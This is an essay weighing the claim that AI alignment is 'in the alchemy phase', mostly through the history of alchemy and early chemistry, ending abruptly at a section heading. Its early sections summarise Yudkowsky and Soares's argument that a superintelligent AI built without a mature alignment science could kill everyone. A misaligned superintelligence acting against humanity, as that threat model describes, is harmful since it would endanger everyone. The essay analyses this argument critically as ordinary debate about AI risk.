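# From alchemy to chemistry, and what that history implies for AI

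## The comparison between AI and alchemy, and the claim it is used to support

People who compare artificial intelligence to alchemy argue that today's AI developers resemble the alchemists, who worked for centuries on metals and medicines without a theory they could use to predict which efforts would succeed. In their view, AI has yet to go through anything like the change that produced modern chemistry. Some machine-learning researchers use the comparison to criticize standards in their own field, as Ali Rahimi did in a 2017 conference talk. Writers who expect disaster from advanced AI use it to argue that nobody should build the most powerful systems yet.

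The best-known version of the larger argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Chapter 11 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. When the book came out, Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, summarised their charge that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build software they do not understand, and that this is closer to alchemy than to science.

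Yudkowsky and Soares expand on the comparison in the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* They write that alchemy was a field in its infancy, so if alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed six different schemes for turning lead into gold, none would have had a chance, though an onlooker might have expected at least one to. They say the same of rabies cures offered by physicians who believed in the four humours (the bodily fluids of ancient medicine). Modern doctors can treat rabies if they see the patient soon after the bite, and modern scientists can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold using atomic physics, but "someone in the immature field doesn't have a chance". They say AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is "still in the alchemy phase".

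The full argument, including the claim about time that readers often take from it, is as follows. An immature field lacks a shared, tested theory that lets people tell in advance which plans will work. People in such a field fail at its hardest problems however many plans they make, as the alchemists failed to make gold. Fields usually mature by trial and error. With an AI far more capable than its makers, however, the first serious error could kill everyone, so developers need that understanding before they build it. The understanding depends on conceptual breakthroughs, new ideas that change which questions a field asks and how it explains its results, and nobody can schedule these. Developers should therefore not build such an AI in the hope that the understanding will arrive in time.

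Most of these steps are about AI, but the step about the set date is about how science develops in general, so the history of chemistry is relevant evidence.

The alchemists' failure is a better match for attempts to control what AI systems pursue than for AI development as a whole, because engineers do build capable systems, whereas no alchemist ever made gold. Adler makes this narrower charge in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that AI companies practise alchemy when they try to aim their systems at particular goals and values. The comparison doesn't have to lead to a gloomy conclusion. Guzey, in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, agrees that alignment used to feel like alchemy, a stuck field without clear problems or solid benchmarks, but, as his title indicates, he thinks this is changing.

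### Terms and dates

Alchemy is the older art of working on metals, minerals and medicines in the laboratory, but most people today use the word for one branch of it, chrysopoeia, the attempt to make gold from other metals. Chrysopoeia is a kind of transmutation, the change of one metal or element into another. Historians use "chymistry" for the single field of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries that later writers divided into alchemy and chemistry. A chymist of 1650 could distil medicines, test ores and look for a way to make gold, and consider it all one trade. Chemistry is the science of what substances are made of and how they react. No chemical reaction can turn one element into another, so chrysopoeia is not part of modern chemistry.

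Scholars in Latin Europe took up alchemy in the twelfth century, when they began to translate Arabic works on it. Medieval alchemy runs from then to about 1500, and chymistry from about 1500 to about 1700. In the eighteenth century, most chemists came to explain burning by phlogiston, a principle of inflammability that they believed left a body as it burned. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier replaced that explanation between roughly 1772 and 1789, and historians call the change in theory, method and language associated with him the Chemical Revolution.

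The year 1100 is an odd starting point given these dates. Alchemists were at work in the Islamic world, but Latin Europe had hardly heard of alchemy, and Lavoisier was almost seven centuries away. Counting from 1700 instead would give about ninety years. Gold is also an odd choice, because Lavoisier's chemistry treated the metals as elements and dropped the alchemists' problem without solving it. The atomic physics that Yudkowsky and Soares mention came more than a century later. So a field can mature without delivering what its founders wanted.

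Historians who have studied alchemists' notebooks and repeated their procedures give an account of the laboratory work that differs from the popular picture of people lost in mysticism. *Alignment's phlogiston*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place), is typical of the popular picture. It describes alchemists as deeply confused about their methods and their chances of success. In its account, they seek the philosophers' stone, eternal youth and the transmutation of metals, and they leave mysticism behind only as the science matures.

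Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of internal settings. Training on data determines these settings; engineers don't write them by hand. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Usage varies, and Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, complains that AI companies dilute the word when they apply it to a chatbot that avoids saying bad things. Superintelligence is AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", in the book's words as quoted by Adler. The book's argument is about what would happen if somebody built such an AI with anything like present methods.

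### Where the claim about time comes from

The claim that breakthroughs cannot be scheduled is an inference from what Yudkowsky and Soares write. They do not state it on the supplement's pages about early warnings or about how long alignment would take, and Soares does not state it in his 2023 essay. Some passages support the inference much better than others.

Soares's essay comes closest. He argues that AI used to be a science, when researchers wanted a working theory of cognition. They did not find one, and most of the field now trains enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand minds. Without a science of artificial minds, Soares thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are "quite dim". He also expects that research into how these systems work will make them more powerful before it makes them safe. He has therefore given up on the plan of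 finishing the alignment work first, unless civilization manages "some uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumphs". He allows that such a breakthrough might come in time, but he does not base a plan on it. He advises stopping entirely rather than pausing to buy time for alignment research.

A second passage comes from the discussion under MIRI's essay *The Problem*, which concludes that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments step in to halt AI development. One commenter discusses whether researchers could use a critical window, perhaps three years of work with near-human AI, to make the scientific breakthroughs that would prevent this. The commenter is more pessimistic about this than the other person in the exchange. But the commenter's doubt is about one short window, which is a much weaker claim than a general rule about breakthroughs.

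Yudkowsky and Soares do give a rough estimate of the time needed in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, another page of the book's supplement (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They write that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough. Three hundred years without retries would probably not be, because researchers who could never watch an AI become radically smarter would very likely settle on a wrong theory. Their precedent is astronomy, where scholars held that the Sun moved around the Earth until Galileo saw through his telescope that Jupiter had moons. They think extra years would help little without the chance to test ideas and survive the failures.

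Their argument requires the theory to be in place before the first superintelligence is built, whatever year that happens. As Adler points out, they do not forecast when somebody will build superintelligence, and they do not think alignment is impossible. "By a set date" is shorthand for the requirement that the theory come before superintelligence, and nobody can predict when either will arrive.

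Yudkowsky was blunter in a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes him as declaring it obvious that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". This forecast of failure is partly a complaint about effort, and the complaint would have little point if effort could make no difference.

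### Three meanings of "cannot be scheduled"

The phrase covers three separate claims:

1. Content: nobody can say in advance what the new idea will be.
2. Date: nobody can say when the new idea will come.
3. Effort: extra people, money or equipment do not make it come sooner.

The claim about content is nearly a logical truth, since anyone who could state the idea in advance would already have it. It holds both for breakthroughs that took a year and for those that took a century, so on its own it gives no reason to expect a long wait.

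The claim about content can be true while the claim about effort is false. Suppose a family finds a damp patch on the ceiling. Nobody can name the cause until someone finds it, and it may be a cracked pipe, a slipped tile, condensation or something the family hasn't thought of. But several plumbers checking different parts of the house will usually find it sooner than one plumber would.

To illustrate the claim about the date, suppose that each plumber has a one-in-ten chance of finding the cause on any given day, independently of the other plumbers and of the days already spent. One plumber will need ten days on average. With three plumbers, the chance that at least one succeeds on a given day is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, and the average wait falls to just under four days. Neither the lone plumber nor the team of three can guarantee an answer within five days, but the lone plumber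 has a 41 per cent chance of finding the cause in that time, and the team has a 79 per cent chance. People who cannot guarantee a deadline may therefore still be able to estimate the odds of meeting it, and to improve those odds.

By the same calculation, three plumbers have no better chance than one if each plumber's daily chance is zero. That could happen because the evidence is missing. If the patch grows only in a storm, twenty plumbers learn nothing in a dry week. It could also happen because nobody can tell a repair from a fresh coat of paint, in which case more plumbers would mostly repaint the patch. Similar problems appear in the case for alarm about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive evidence about superintelligence arrives only with superintelligence itself, and Soares argues that without a mature science no bureaucracy could reliably distinguish real solutions to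 alignment from fake ones.

Practical advice depends on which claims are true. If only the claim about content holds, a deadline for solving alignment is an ordinary research gamble, and its backers can reasonably ask for more money and people. If nobody can put useful odds on a date, Soares has good reason to refuse to stake everything on theory being ready in time. If the claim about effort also holds, there is little point in the programme proposed in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025). That position paper argues that the alignment of superintelligence is achievable and that the research should go ahead now.

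None of the six plans for making gold in the year 1100 could have worked, because the people who drew them up shared the same ignorance of what metals are, and a seventh plan would have changed nothing. But the alchemists' work in their workshops was not necessarily wasted. They also heated, dissolved, distilled and weighed many substances. Although this didn't help them make gold, it may have helped chemistry develop, depending on what they did and how well they did it.

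## What early modern alchemists did in the laboratory

For much of the twentieth century, historians of science thought alchemists had done their laboratory work badly. A. R. Hall wrote in 1954 that alchemical writers were "utterly incapable of distinguishing true from false", and that alchemy had given science very little theory. *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World* (Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman, 2014) quotes him as an example of a view that scholars began to abandon in the 1980s. Until about then, according to the historian Lawrence Principe, *Isis*, one of the leading journals in the history of science, refused any articles on alchemy (Inside Science, *Alchemy Renaissance*, 2011).

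Principe, who has doctorates in chemistry and the history of science, and William Newman did much to change how alchemists are seen. They read the alchemists' private notes as well as their published books, worked out which substances the code names stood for, and tried some of the procedures themselves. They concluded that the alchemists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were serious experimenters.

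### Why gold-making seemed possible

Most alchemists believed that metals were compounds. According to the magazine Distillations, they thought that metals contained mercury and sulphur in varying amounts, and that metals grew and matured underground. The names mercury and sulphur referred more to principles than to the ordinary substances. Mercury was whatever made a metal heavy, shiny and able to melt, and sulphur was whatever gave it colour and made it flammable. Gold was the mature metal, with pure ingredients in the right proportions, while lead had impure ingredients or the wrong proportions. On this theory, an alchemist who turned lead into gold would only be adjusting the proportions, in months rather than the centuries it took underground.

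Everyday experience seemed to support the theory. Lead ore often contains a little silver, which looked like lead turning into a better metal. Craftsmen knew that heating copper with calamine, an earth that contains zinc, turned it golden, and that the fumes of mercury or arsenic turned it silvery. In *The Secrets of Alchemy*, Principe (2013) suggests that such colour changes may have led Zosimos of Panopolis, who worked in Egypt around 300, to look for processes that would change the metal itself. Zosimos also noticed that sulphur vapour, which whitens most things, makes a yellow solid with mercury. He was right to be struck by this, because a compound's properties are not an average of its ingredients' properties. If two familiar substances could combine into something so unlike either, gold might be another such combination.

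A modern chemist would say that the golden copper is brass, an alloy that still contains the copper. But chemists could show that a metal was an element only by repeatedly failing to break it down, and they remained unsure for a long time. In the 1850s, Principe notes, respected chemists were again wondering whether metals might be compounds. The Academy of Sciences in Paris appointed a committee to examine the claims of Cyprien Théodore Tiffereau, a chemist and photographer who said he had turned silver into gold in Mexico. Neither he nor anyone else could repeat the result in Paris. In 1891 he proposed that microbes had turned the silver into gold, and that the air in Paris lacked the right ones.

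Alchemists worked from theories, and Principe rejects the common belief that they mixed things at random in the hope of gold. But the theory had never passed a test on gold. They could infer from it that gold-making was possible, and roughly where to look. When a recipe failed, they could blame impure ingredients or a badly managed fire and keep the theory. This excuse was sometimes reasonable, because impurities did decide the outcome of many procedures.

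### George Starkey's notebooks

The fullest evidence of how an alchemist worked comes from the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey (1628–1665), which are the main source for Newman and Principe's *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002). Starkey was a native of Bermuda who studied at Harvard. According to the New York Review of Books, a physician named Richard Palgrave introduced him to alchemy in 1644. He moved to London in 1650, taught chymistry to the young Robert Boyle, and published under the name Eirenaeus Philalethes.

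According to a review of that book in American Scientist (2003), Starkey started from what earlier authors had written, made a conjecture, ran experiments and drew conclusions. His notebooks are plain and clear, but his published works are full of allegory and deliberately leave out steps and ingredients, so anyone who judged him by those alone would get a poor idea of how he worked.

One of his projects began with a story told by the Roman poet Ovid, in which the blacksmith god Vulcan catches his wife Venus in bed with Mars, traps the pair in a fine bronze net and puts them on show to the other gods. Alchemists used the names of gods as code for metals, with Mars standing for iron and Venus for copper. According to Indiana University's pages on Newton's alchemy, Starkey argued that Ovid was really describing an alloy. To make it, the alchemist uses hot iron to remove the sulphur from stibnite,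 an ore of antimony and sulphur, and then adds copper to the metallic antimony that remains. Small, regular crystals form on the alloy's surface, and Starkey took them for a network and called the alloy "the net".

The trial showed less than Starkey thought. The alloy exists, and anyone who follows the procedure can look for the crystals, but they are not evidence that Ovid knew anything about antimony. Starkey could not test by experiment whether he was misreading the poem. His respect for old books gave him ideas to try, some of which worked, and each success made the books seem more reliable than they were.

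Starkey treated his own inspirations more strictly. In a letter of early 1652, which Altonen quotes, he announced that God had opened the gates of nature to him and given him both the understanding and the possession of an "immortal liquor", a powerful solvent. He tested even divine revelations in the laboratory, as a review in American Scientist points out, and the tests did not always confirm them. The review compares these revelations to the dreams and flashes of insight that later scientists have reported before a discovery.

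Starkey never made gold, but he wrote instructions for "philosophic mercury", a specially prepared mercury that he believed was a component of the philosophers' stone, the substance meant to turn other metals into gold. The preparation used silver and antimony refined with iron. According to the Science History Institute, Isaac Newton copied the instructions by hand without knowing that Starkey had written them. A procedure like this has many stages, and its final test, making gold, had never succeeded. Starkey could correct a mistake about an alloy within days, because he could see whether the alloy formed. When the whole scheme failed, he had no successful case to compare it with and no good way to tell which stage was wrong, or whether the goal itself was impossible.

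### Van Helmont's weighings

Starkey learned much of his method from the writings of Joan Baptista van Helmont, a physician from Brussels who died in 1644. In his best-known experiment, van Helmont dried 200 pounds of earth in an oven, put it in a pot, and planted a five-pound willow in it. For five years he gave the tree only rainwater or distilled water, and covered the pot to keep out dust. At the end the tree weighed 169 pounds and about three ounces, not counting the leaves it had shed in four autumns. He dried the earth again and found it had lost only about two ounces. He concluded that 164 pounds of wood, bark and root had come from water alone.

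Van Helmont's weighing was good, but his conclusion was wrong. A willow takes the carbon in its wood from carbon dioxide in the air, and the missing two ounces of earth could well have been minerals that the tree had absorbed. He accounted for the soil, water and tree, but it did not occur to him to include air. Yet he coined the word "gas" and used it for what burning charcoal gives off. He reasoned that if 62 pounds of oak charcoal left one pound of ash, the other 61 pounds must have escaped as gas. That gas is mostly carbon dioxide, the same substance from which his willow had drawn its carbon.

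In another experiment, van Helmont melted sand with a large amount of alkali to make a glass that dissolves in water. When he added enough acid to the solution to neutralise the alkali, the sand settled to the bottom, and he reported that it weighed the same as before he had made it into glass. He took this to show that the sand had been in the clear liquid all along. He held that weight is always conserved, an idea that people often credit to Lavoisier.

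Lavoisier is famous for his "balance sheets", in which he weighed everything that went into a reaction and everything that came out. Newman and Principe trace this technique back to van Helmont. According to American Scientist's summary of their proposal, Lavoisier took it from Wilhelm Homberg, a chemist at the Academy of Sciences in Paris in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, who had adopted it from Starkey, who had adopted it from van Helmont.

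No two neighbours in the line from Van Helmont through Starkey and Homberg to Lavoisier can have worked together. Van Helmont died when Starkey was sixteen and living in Massachusetts, Starkey died when Homberg was a boy, and Homberg died in 1715, twenty-eight years before Lavoisier was born. If careful weighing passed down this line, it must have done so through books, intermediaries and the habits of institutions. That is quite possible, since Homberg greatly influenced later French chemists. But assayers, who measure how much precious metal an ore or coin contains, had been weighing samples before and after treatment since the Middle Ages, and a French chemist of the 1770s could have learned the method from them. It seems safe to say that careful weighing was an old practice by Lavoisier's time, and it is a reasonable conjecture that it reached him through Homberg.

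### Modern repetitions of old recipes

An orderly notebook can still be wrong, and van Helmont could have made up the weights he recorded. One way to check alchemists' claims is to follow their recipes. Principe did this with a medicine from *The Triumphal Chariot of Antimony*, a book published in 1604 under the name Basil Valentine. Antimony compounds are poisonous, and physicians used them to make patients vomit. Valentine promised to separate the poison from a harmless healing part, which he called the sulphur of antimony. This fit the teaching of Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century physician whose followers made medicines by separating the useful parts of substances from the harmful ones.

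The recipe begins with glass of antimony. Valentine tells the reader to grind the ore, roast it slowly until it turns light grey, melt the grey "ash" and pour it out as a beautiful yellow glass. He apologises for starting with something so easy. Principe spent two or three hours at a time heating and stirring antimony sulphide, but he got a dirty grey lump every time, even when he changed the temperature and the length of the roasting.

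Valentine had specified Hungarian antimony, so Principe eventually obtained some ore from Eastern Europe. He treated it exactly as before, and this time he got the yellow glass. Analysis showed that the ore contained about 1 or 2 per cent quartz by weight. To check that the quartz was the cause, Principe remelted the failed lumps with a pinch of powdered quartz, and they turned into golden glass as well.

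Principe then powdered the glass and soaked it in vinegar, which should have turned red. The glass he had made with added quartz gave no colour even after weeks of stirring, and the glass from the ore gave only a pale red after several days. The colour came from iron acetate, a compound of iron and the acid in vinegar, but the ore contained far too little iron to explain the amounts that Valentine claimed to have made. Valentine had stirred the roasting ore with an iron hook and the molten glass with an iron rod, a detail that Principe had disregarded. Antimony compounds corrode iron quickly, and the "sulphur of antimony" was iron from these tools, with no antimony in it.

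Almost everything Valentine reported was true. The vinegar extract is poisonous because some antimony dissolves along with the iron. Alcohol then dissolves only the iron acetate and leaves the antimony behind, so the final product is harmless and, as he said, slightly sweet. But his explanation was wrong. He believed he had drawn a medicine out of a poison, and since his method produced a harmless medicine from a poison each time he tried it, repeating it could only strengthen that belief.

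An alchemical recipe that fails today may have worked for its author. Principe describes a procedure by John of Rupescissa, a fourteenth-century French friar, for making a white substance from mercury, vitriol (a metal sulphate) and saltpetre. The product must have been mercuric chloride, which can't be made from the listed ingredients because none of them contains chlorine. Common salt would supply it. Either John's saltpetre contained a lot of salt, as crude saltpetre usually did, or he left salt out of the recipe to protect his secret. Late in the book he remarks that "the whole secret is in salt."

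A historian could explain away the failure of any recipe, however foolish, by assuming a hidden ingredient. Principe's work on the glass is convincing because he tested that assumption. He found quartz in the ore, and adding quartz to the failed samples changed the result. For John's recipe, he has the chemistry of the product and a hint in the text, which is good evidence but not a test.

Newton left about a million words on alchemy, some of them on pages that his acids damaged. Newman has repeated some of Newton's experiments. In *Going for Gold*, a review of Newman's book on Newton's alchemy, Levitin writes that repeating them solved many puzzles in the manuscripts and showed how Newton combined decoding old texts with his own trials. Newton never found the inner principle of metals that he was looking for. Levitin admires the book but thinks Newman may have gone too far in suggesting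 that chymical ideas about mixed substances influenced Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours.

### What archaeologists found, and what alchemists made

Excavated laboratories provide a check on what alchemists chose to write down. Shackelford (2011), in *Chymists and Chymistry*, reviews two such studies. Marcos Martinón-Torres analysed crucibles, the pots in which chymists melted their materials, and found traces of the chemicals they had held. The crucibles' form and composition stayed fairly constant in early modern central Europe, and he used them to show how widely the technology had spread.

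R. Werner Soukup surveyed the finds from Oberstockstall Castle in Austria, where the Fugger family owned a laboratory in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. An alloy of gold, silver and copper indicates that the laboratory mainly tested the output of mines in the Tyrol so that the owners knew where to invest. Residues of antimony trichloride and calomel (a compound of mercury and chlorine) suggest that the staff also made Paracelsian medicines.

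The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had an alchemical laboratory under his observatory on the island of Ven. In 2024 Kaare Lund Rasmussen and Poul Grinder-Hansen published measurements on five fragments of glass and pottery from the site. On four of them they found unusual amounts of metals including gold, mercury, antimony and tungsten. The first three fit Brahe's known interest in medicines. The tungsten is harder to explain, because chemists did not identify it until the eighteenth century. Brahe may have handled a mineral that contained it without knowing.

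Residues like these show which materials people handled, but seldom why. Mercury in a pot could have come from making a medicine, testing ore or trying to make gold. Rich owners such as the Fuggers and Brahe could also afford equipment that a poor alchemist could not. Still, the finds are consistent with the written evidence that one laboratory might serve several trades.

Alchemists developed many useful techniques and materials. Principe credits them with perfecting distillation, which involves boiling a mixture and collecting the vapour of one part of it. They used it to make strong acids, which became essential for separating metals, and to extract alcohol from wine. John of Rupescissa observed that meat rots quickly in the open air but keeps in alcohol, and he hoped that alcohol would preserve people as well. Newman's list in Inside Science also includes metal assaying, refined salts,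 dyes and pigments, glass and ceramics, fertilisers, perfumes and cosmetics. In Hamburg around 1669, Hennig Brand boiled down a large quantity of urine in search of the philosophers' stone and obtained phosphorus, which glows in the dark. He was the first person known to have discovered an element that nobody had used before.

Brand's discovery shows how a search for one thing can yield another, but not all these products can be credited to the gold-making theory. Potters and dyers had made progress without it, and many alchemists worked on medicines and ores for their own sake.

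Hall's verdict is inconsistent with this evidence. Valentine accurately described what he saw, Starkey tested his ideas, and a banking family was willing to rely on the work done in the laboratory at Oberstockstall. Some alchemists also held their colleagues to a high standard. The chymist Samuel Duclos, who joined the Academy in Paris in 1666, went through Boyle's reports one by one and criticised him for not repeating experiments often enough. According to Shackelford, Victor Boantza, who studied the episode, considers Duclos the more skilled and learned of the two.

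Some alchemists committed fraud. Shackelford recounts the case of Hans Nüschler, who signed a contract with Duke Friedrich of Württemberg to make gold from silver and to prove his method at his own expense. When the trials failed, he cheated, and the duke's men caught and hanged him. The historian Tara Nummedal argues that he is unlikely to have accepted such terms unless he believed in his method at the start. That seems likely, though his belief doesn't show that he was skilled. Historians know most about the alchemists who left notebooks, held posts or became famous for other reasons, and those people were probably better than average.

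### Brian Vickers and the charge of apology

Brian Vickers, a scholar of Renaissance literature, has been the most persistent critic of the revision. In a long 2008 review, he accused Newman and others of becoming apologists for alchemy. He has argued since the 1980s that alchemy belonged with astrology, number mysticism and natural magic in a single system of occult sciences. In his view, this system depended on symbols and analogies, resisted change for about two thousand years, and contributed nothing to the new science of the seventeenth century. He describes Starkey's life as a series of quests for revelation and does not consider him a forerunner of industrial or pharmaceutical chemistry.

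In *Brian Vickers on Alchemy and the Occult*, a reply in *Perspectives on Science*, Newman (2009) argues that the evidence for this reading of Starkey is thin. It consists of Starkey's prayers for success and thanks to God, which nearly any believer of the time would have written. The notebooks also candidly describe his drunkenness and erotic dreams, and few people would base a theory of alchemy on those.

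Newman's main argument is that the occult sciences were not a single system, since thinkers accepted some and rejected others. Al-Kindi, a ninth-century philosopher whose works were fundamental to astrology and talismanic magic, opposed alchemy. Avicenna opposed both alchemy and astrology, yet he thought that an unusually powerful soul could act on matter by will alone. The medieval author known as Geber, who wrote one of the most important textbooks of alchemy, told his readers not to bother with astrological timing. He reasoned that the stars influenced all materials every day, so an alchemist needed only to prepare the experiment properly.

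These examples refute the claim that religion was central for all alchemists at all times, but not the claim that it was central for some. Heinrich Khunrath, a German physician of the late sixteenth century, treated prayer and experiment as two parts of the same work, and he read the *Emerald Tablet*, a revered ancient text, as a statement about the unity of the cosmos. His contemporary Andreas Libavius read the same text as coded laboratory instructions. An accurate history has to include both men. But to make his case, Vickers has to show that religion spoiled the experiments, not just that it was present, and it apparently did not spoil Starkey's.

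Newman also criticizes the older historians on whom Vickers's outlook depends. In 1962 Hall called alchemy "the greatest obstacle to the development of rational chemistry". Newman points out that eighteenth-century chemists still used the alchemists' apparatus, materials and theories, and that Hall later modified his opinion.

### Alan Chalmers and the path to chemistry

The philosopher Alan Chalmers accepts that chymists did useful experiments. He disagrees with Newman about how their work led to modern chemistry.

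In *Atoms and Alchemy* (2006), Newman argued that alchemists supplied experimental grounds for believing that matter consists of lasting particles. In the central experiment, a chymist dissolves silver in nitric acid and gets a clear liquid. Adding potassium carbonate makes a powder settle out, and strong heat turns this powder back into silver. Daniel Sennert, a professor at Wittenberg, took the return of the silver as proof that tiny particles of it had survived in the liquid, whereas many Aristotelian philosophers held that ingredients cease to exist in a true mixture. Newman showed that Boyle borrowed such arguments from Sennert without crediting him, and presented Boyle's theory of particles as part of what put chemistry on its modern course.

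Chalmers, in *The Emergence of Modern Chemistry With No Debt to Atomism*, replies that this theory helped no one in the laboratory. Boyle explained the properties of substances by the size, shape and motion of their particles. Nobody could observe these, so he could choose whatever shapes fitted the result, and a theory that can be made to fit any result doesn't help anyone decide what to try next. Chalmers contrasts this with Boyle's successful work on air, which relied on pressure and springiness, properties Boyle could measure without knowing what air was made of.

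Chalmers thinks chemists needed ideas at a similar level. They had to distinguish pure substances from mixtures, and to think of a compound as something they could build from its components and take apart again. He follows the historian Ursula Klein, who traces these ideas to metallurgy and pharmacy. Sixteenth-century metalworkers separated silver from gold with nitric acid, then recovered the silver by adding copper. They described this much as they would have described sieving, as removing one part from another. By the early eighteenth century, French chemists had turned this practical knowledge into a general way of thinking about chemical combination, without mentioning atoms. In *Boyle and the origins of modern chemistry*, Chalmers (2010) adds that Boyle's chemistry supported his theory of matter less strongly than either Boyle or Newman supposed.

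A dispute in the Paris Academy fits this account. Etienne-François Geoffroy produced iron by heating oil with clay or wood ash, and thought he had made it from other ingredients. Louis Lémery, who favoured explanations based on the shapes and motions of particles, said that the iron was already in the wood because the tree had drawn it up from the soil. Lémery was right that plants contain iron. But Shackelford, citing a study by Bernard Joly, reports that Lémery's style of explanation soon became obsolete, while Geoffroy's more traditional ideas contributed to the later theory of affinity, the tendency of one substance to combine with another in preference to a third.

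Newman responded in *How not to integrate the history and philosophy of science* (2010). He accuses Chalmers of confusing historical questions with philosophical ones, and maintains that the main claims of his own book are untouched. He also says Chalmers understands Boyle's philosophy too narrowly. Boyle recognised "subordinate causes", which lie between the visible facts and the ultimate particles, and defended their use in a dispute with the philosopher Henry More in the 1670s. If Newman is right, pressure and springiness were part of Boyle's philosophy and can't count as evidence against it. Chalmers published a further response in 2011.

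Newman and Chalmers are partly answering different questions. There is a good case for Newman's claim that laboratory work persuaded Sennert and Boyle that matter consists of particles, and for Chalmers's claim that this belief did little to help chemists find out how substances combine. They can both be right, since an experiment may support a theory that is of little use for designing more experiments. They do disagree about what put chemistry on its modern course. Chalmers seems to have the stronger case there, because he and Klein can point to particular operations with metals and salts that later chemists kept and built on.

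Even so, Chalmers's account also traces chemistry to the chymists' workshops, because metallurgy and pharmacy were branches of chymistry and the people who practised them often believed in transmutation. The case for some inheritance is therefore strong on either account. It is harder to show that the inheritance led directly to Lavoisier, because the chymists who kept balance sheets were separated by gaps of a generation and the particle theories had no clear use. Eighteenth-century chemists got their acids and furnaces from the chymists, but they also got the phlogiston theory of burning, which Lavoisier would have to overthrow. As Newman himself points out, Georg Ernst Stahl derived that theory from a version of the Paracelsian doctrine that metals and minerals consist of mercury, sulphur and salt.

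## How alchemy and chemistry became two subjects

In 1650, people used "alchemist" and "chemist" for the same work, so it would have made little sense to ask which one George Starkey was. By 1740, French writers were treating chemistry as a useful science and alchemy as an old superstition about gold. Most of the leading chemists in Paris still thought gold could be made, so this change did not come from a discovery that gold-making was impossible.

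### One field with two names

The word "alchemy" came into Latin from Arabic, and its first syllable is the Arabic for "the". Newman and Principe's *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998) examined how seventeenth-century writers used "alchemy", "chemistry" and their equivalents in other languages. It found that the deliberate restriction of "alchemy" to the transmutation of metals was not widely accepted until the end of the century, "if even then". Many modern historians had assumed that "chemistry" in an old book meant something like the present science, and that "alchemy" meant gold-making. That assumption made it easy to attribute the field's successes to chemistry and its failures to alchemy.

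Andreas Libavius, who read the *Emerald Tablet* as coded laboratory instructions, called his 1597 textbook *Alchemia*. He argued that the art should serve many technical and medical purposes, and Eddy and colleagues say he played an important part in founding the tradition of chemical textbooks. Critics also did not distinguish between the words "alchemy" and "chemistry". In 1678 the physicist Edme Mariotte complained about the impostures of "astrologers and chemists", and Boyle apologised for spending time on "such an empty and deceitful study" as chymistry.

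The textbooks later helped to divide the field. Some writers mistakenly thought that the Arabic "al" marked a thing as lofty, so that "alchemy" meant a higher chymistry, the kind that transmutes metals. Nicolas Lémery repeated this mistake in his popular *Cours de chymie*, and Newman and Principe consider him the main figure in narrowing the word's meaning. In the 1679 edition he also attacked transmutation itself, ridiculing the weakest theories behind it and claiming that all gold-making was fraud. Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, finds the reasons for this sudden attack unclear, because people had made such accusations since the Middle Ages.

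The narrow meaning spread over the following decades. Pousse's *Examen des principes des Alchymistes sur la pierre philosophale* (Paris, 1711) already used "Alchymistes" for people with theories about the philosophers' stone. In 1739 the abbé Pluche contrasted *la chimie*, an admirable science, with *l'alchimie*, a discredited superstition. Principe considers the separation complete in French by then. English spelling took longer to settle. A London book of 1727, quoted by Today in Science History, still prescribed "chemistry" in place of the usual "chymistry".

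### The Paris Academy's reputation

The Academy of Sciences in Paris gave chemistry its first stable institutional home. When the Academy reorganised itself in 1699, it reserved thirty posts for particular sciences and gave five of them to chemistry, which put the subject on an equal footing with astronomy and mathematics almost for the first time. In Principe's account, this made some people nervous, because chemistry was smelly work with links to trade, and playwrights portrayed chymists as cheats and fools. Christophle Glaser, who lectured on chemistry at the royal garden, had been imprisoned in the Bastille on a charge of poisoning.

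The Academy's administrators had tried to keep gold-making out from the start. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the minister who founded the Academy in 1666, forbade its members to work on the philosophers' stone. His successor Louvois repeated the order in 1686, shortly after the death of Samuel Duclos, who had looked for the stone in the Academy's own laboratory. According to *Rêves d'or* (Principe, 2017), the next minister, Pontchartrain, explained in 1692 that Louis XIV did not want people to believe that his coins contained manufactured gold. Some people thought alchemists' gold was inferior to natural gold, so a rumour that the coins contained it could have lowered the value of the currency, which gave the king a motive for the ban whether or not gold-making worked.

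The chemists ignored these orders. Wilhelm Homberg, the Academy's chief chemist from 1691 to 1715, worked for years on the same "philosophic mercury" as Starkey. He also taught chemistry to the Duke of Orléans, the king's nephew, and they used an enormous burning lens to try to turn silver into gold with sunlight. Homberg claimed in the Academy's published *Mémoires* that he had turned some mercury into gold. In 1712, after two deaths in the royal family, people accused him of poisoning, and only the king's intervention kept him out of the Bastille.

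Bernard de Fontenelle, the Academy's permanent secretary, had to present all this to the public. He preferred sciences that could start from axioms, as geometry does, and he valued chemistry mainly as a help to medicine. In his obituary of Homberg, Fontenelle described him as "too capable to aspire to the Philosophers' Stone". But Homberg had described in print how he tried to make silver from mercury with an oil distilled from human faeces.

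The Royal Society in London had similar worries. Its defender Joseph Glanvill wrote in 1668 that its fellows had laid gold-making aside and made chymistry honest and intelligible. But Boyle, one of its most famous fellows, spent forty years looking for the secret of the philosophers' stone. The science writer Philip Ball recounts that early eighteenth-century editors quietly removed the traces of alchemical interests from Boyle's and Newton's works.

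### Geoffroy's paper on frauds

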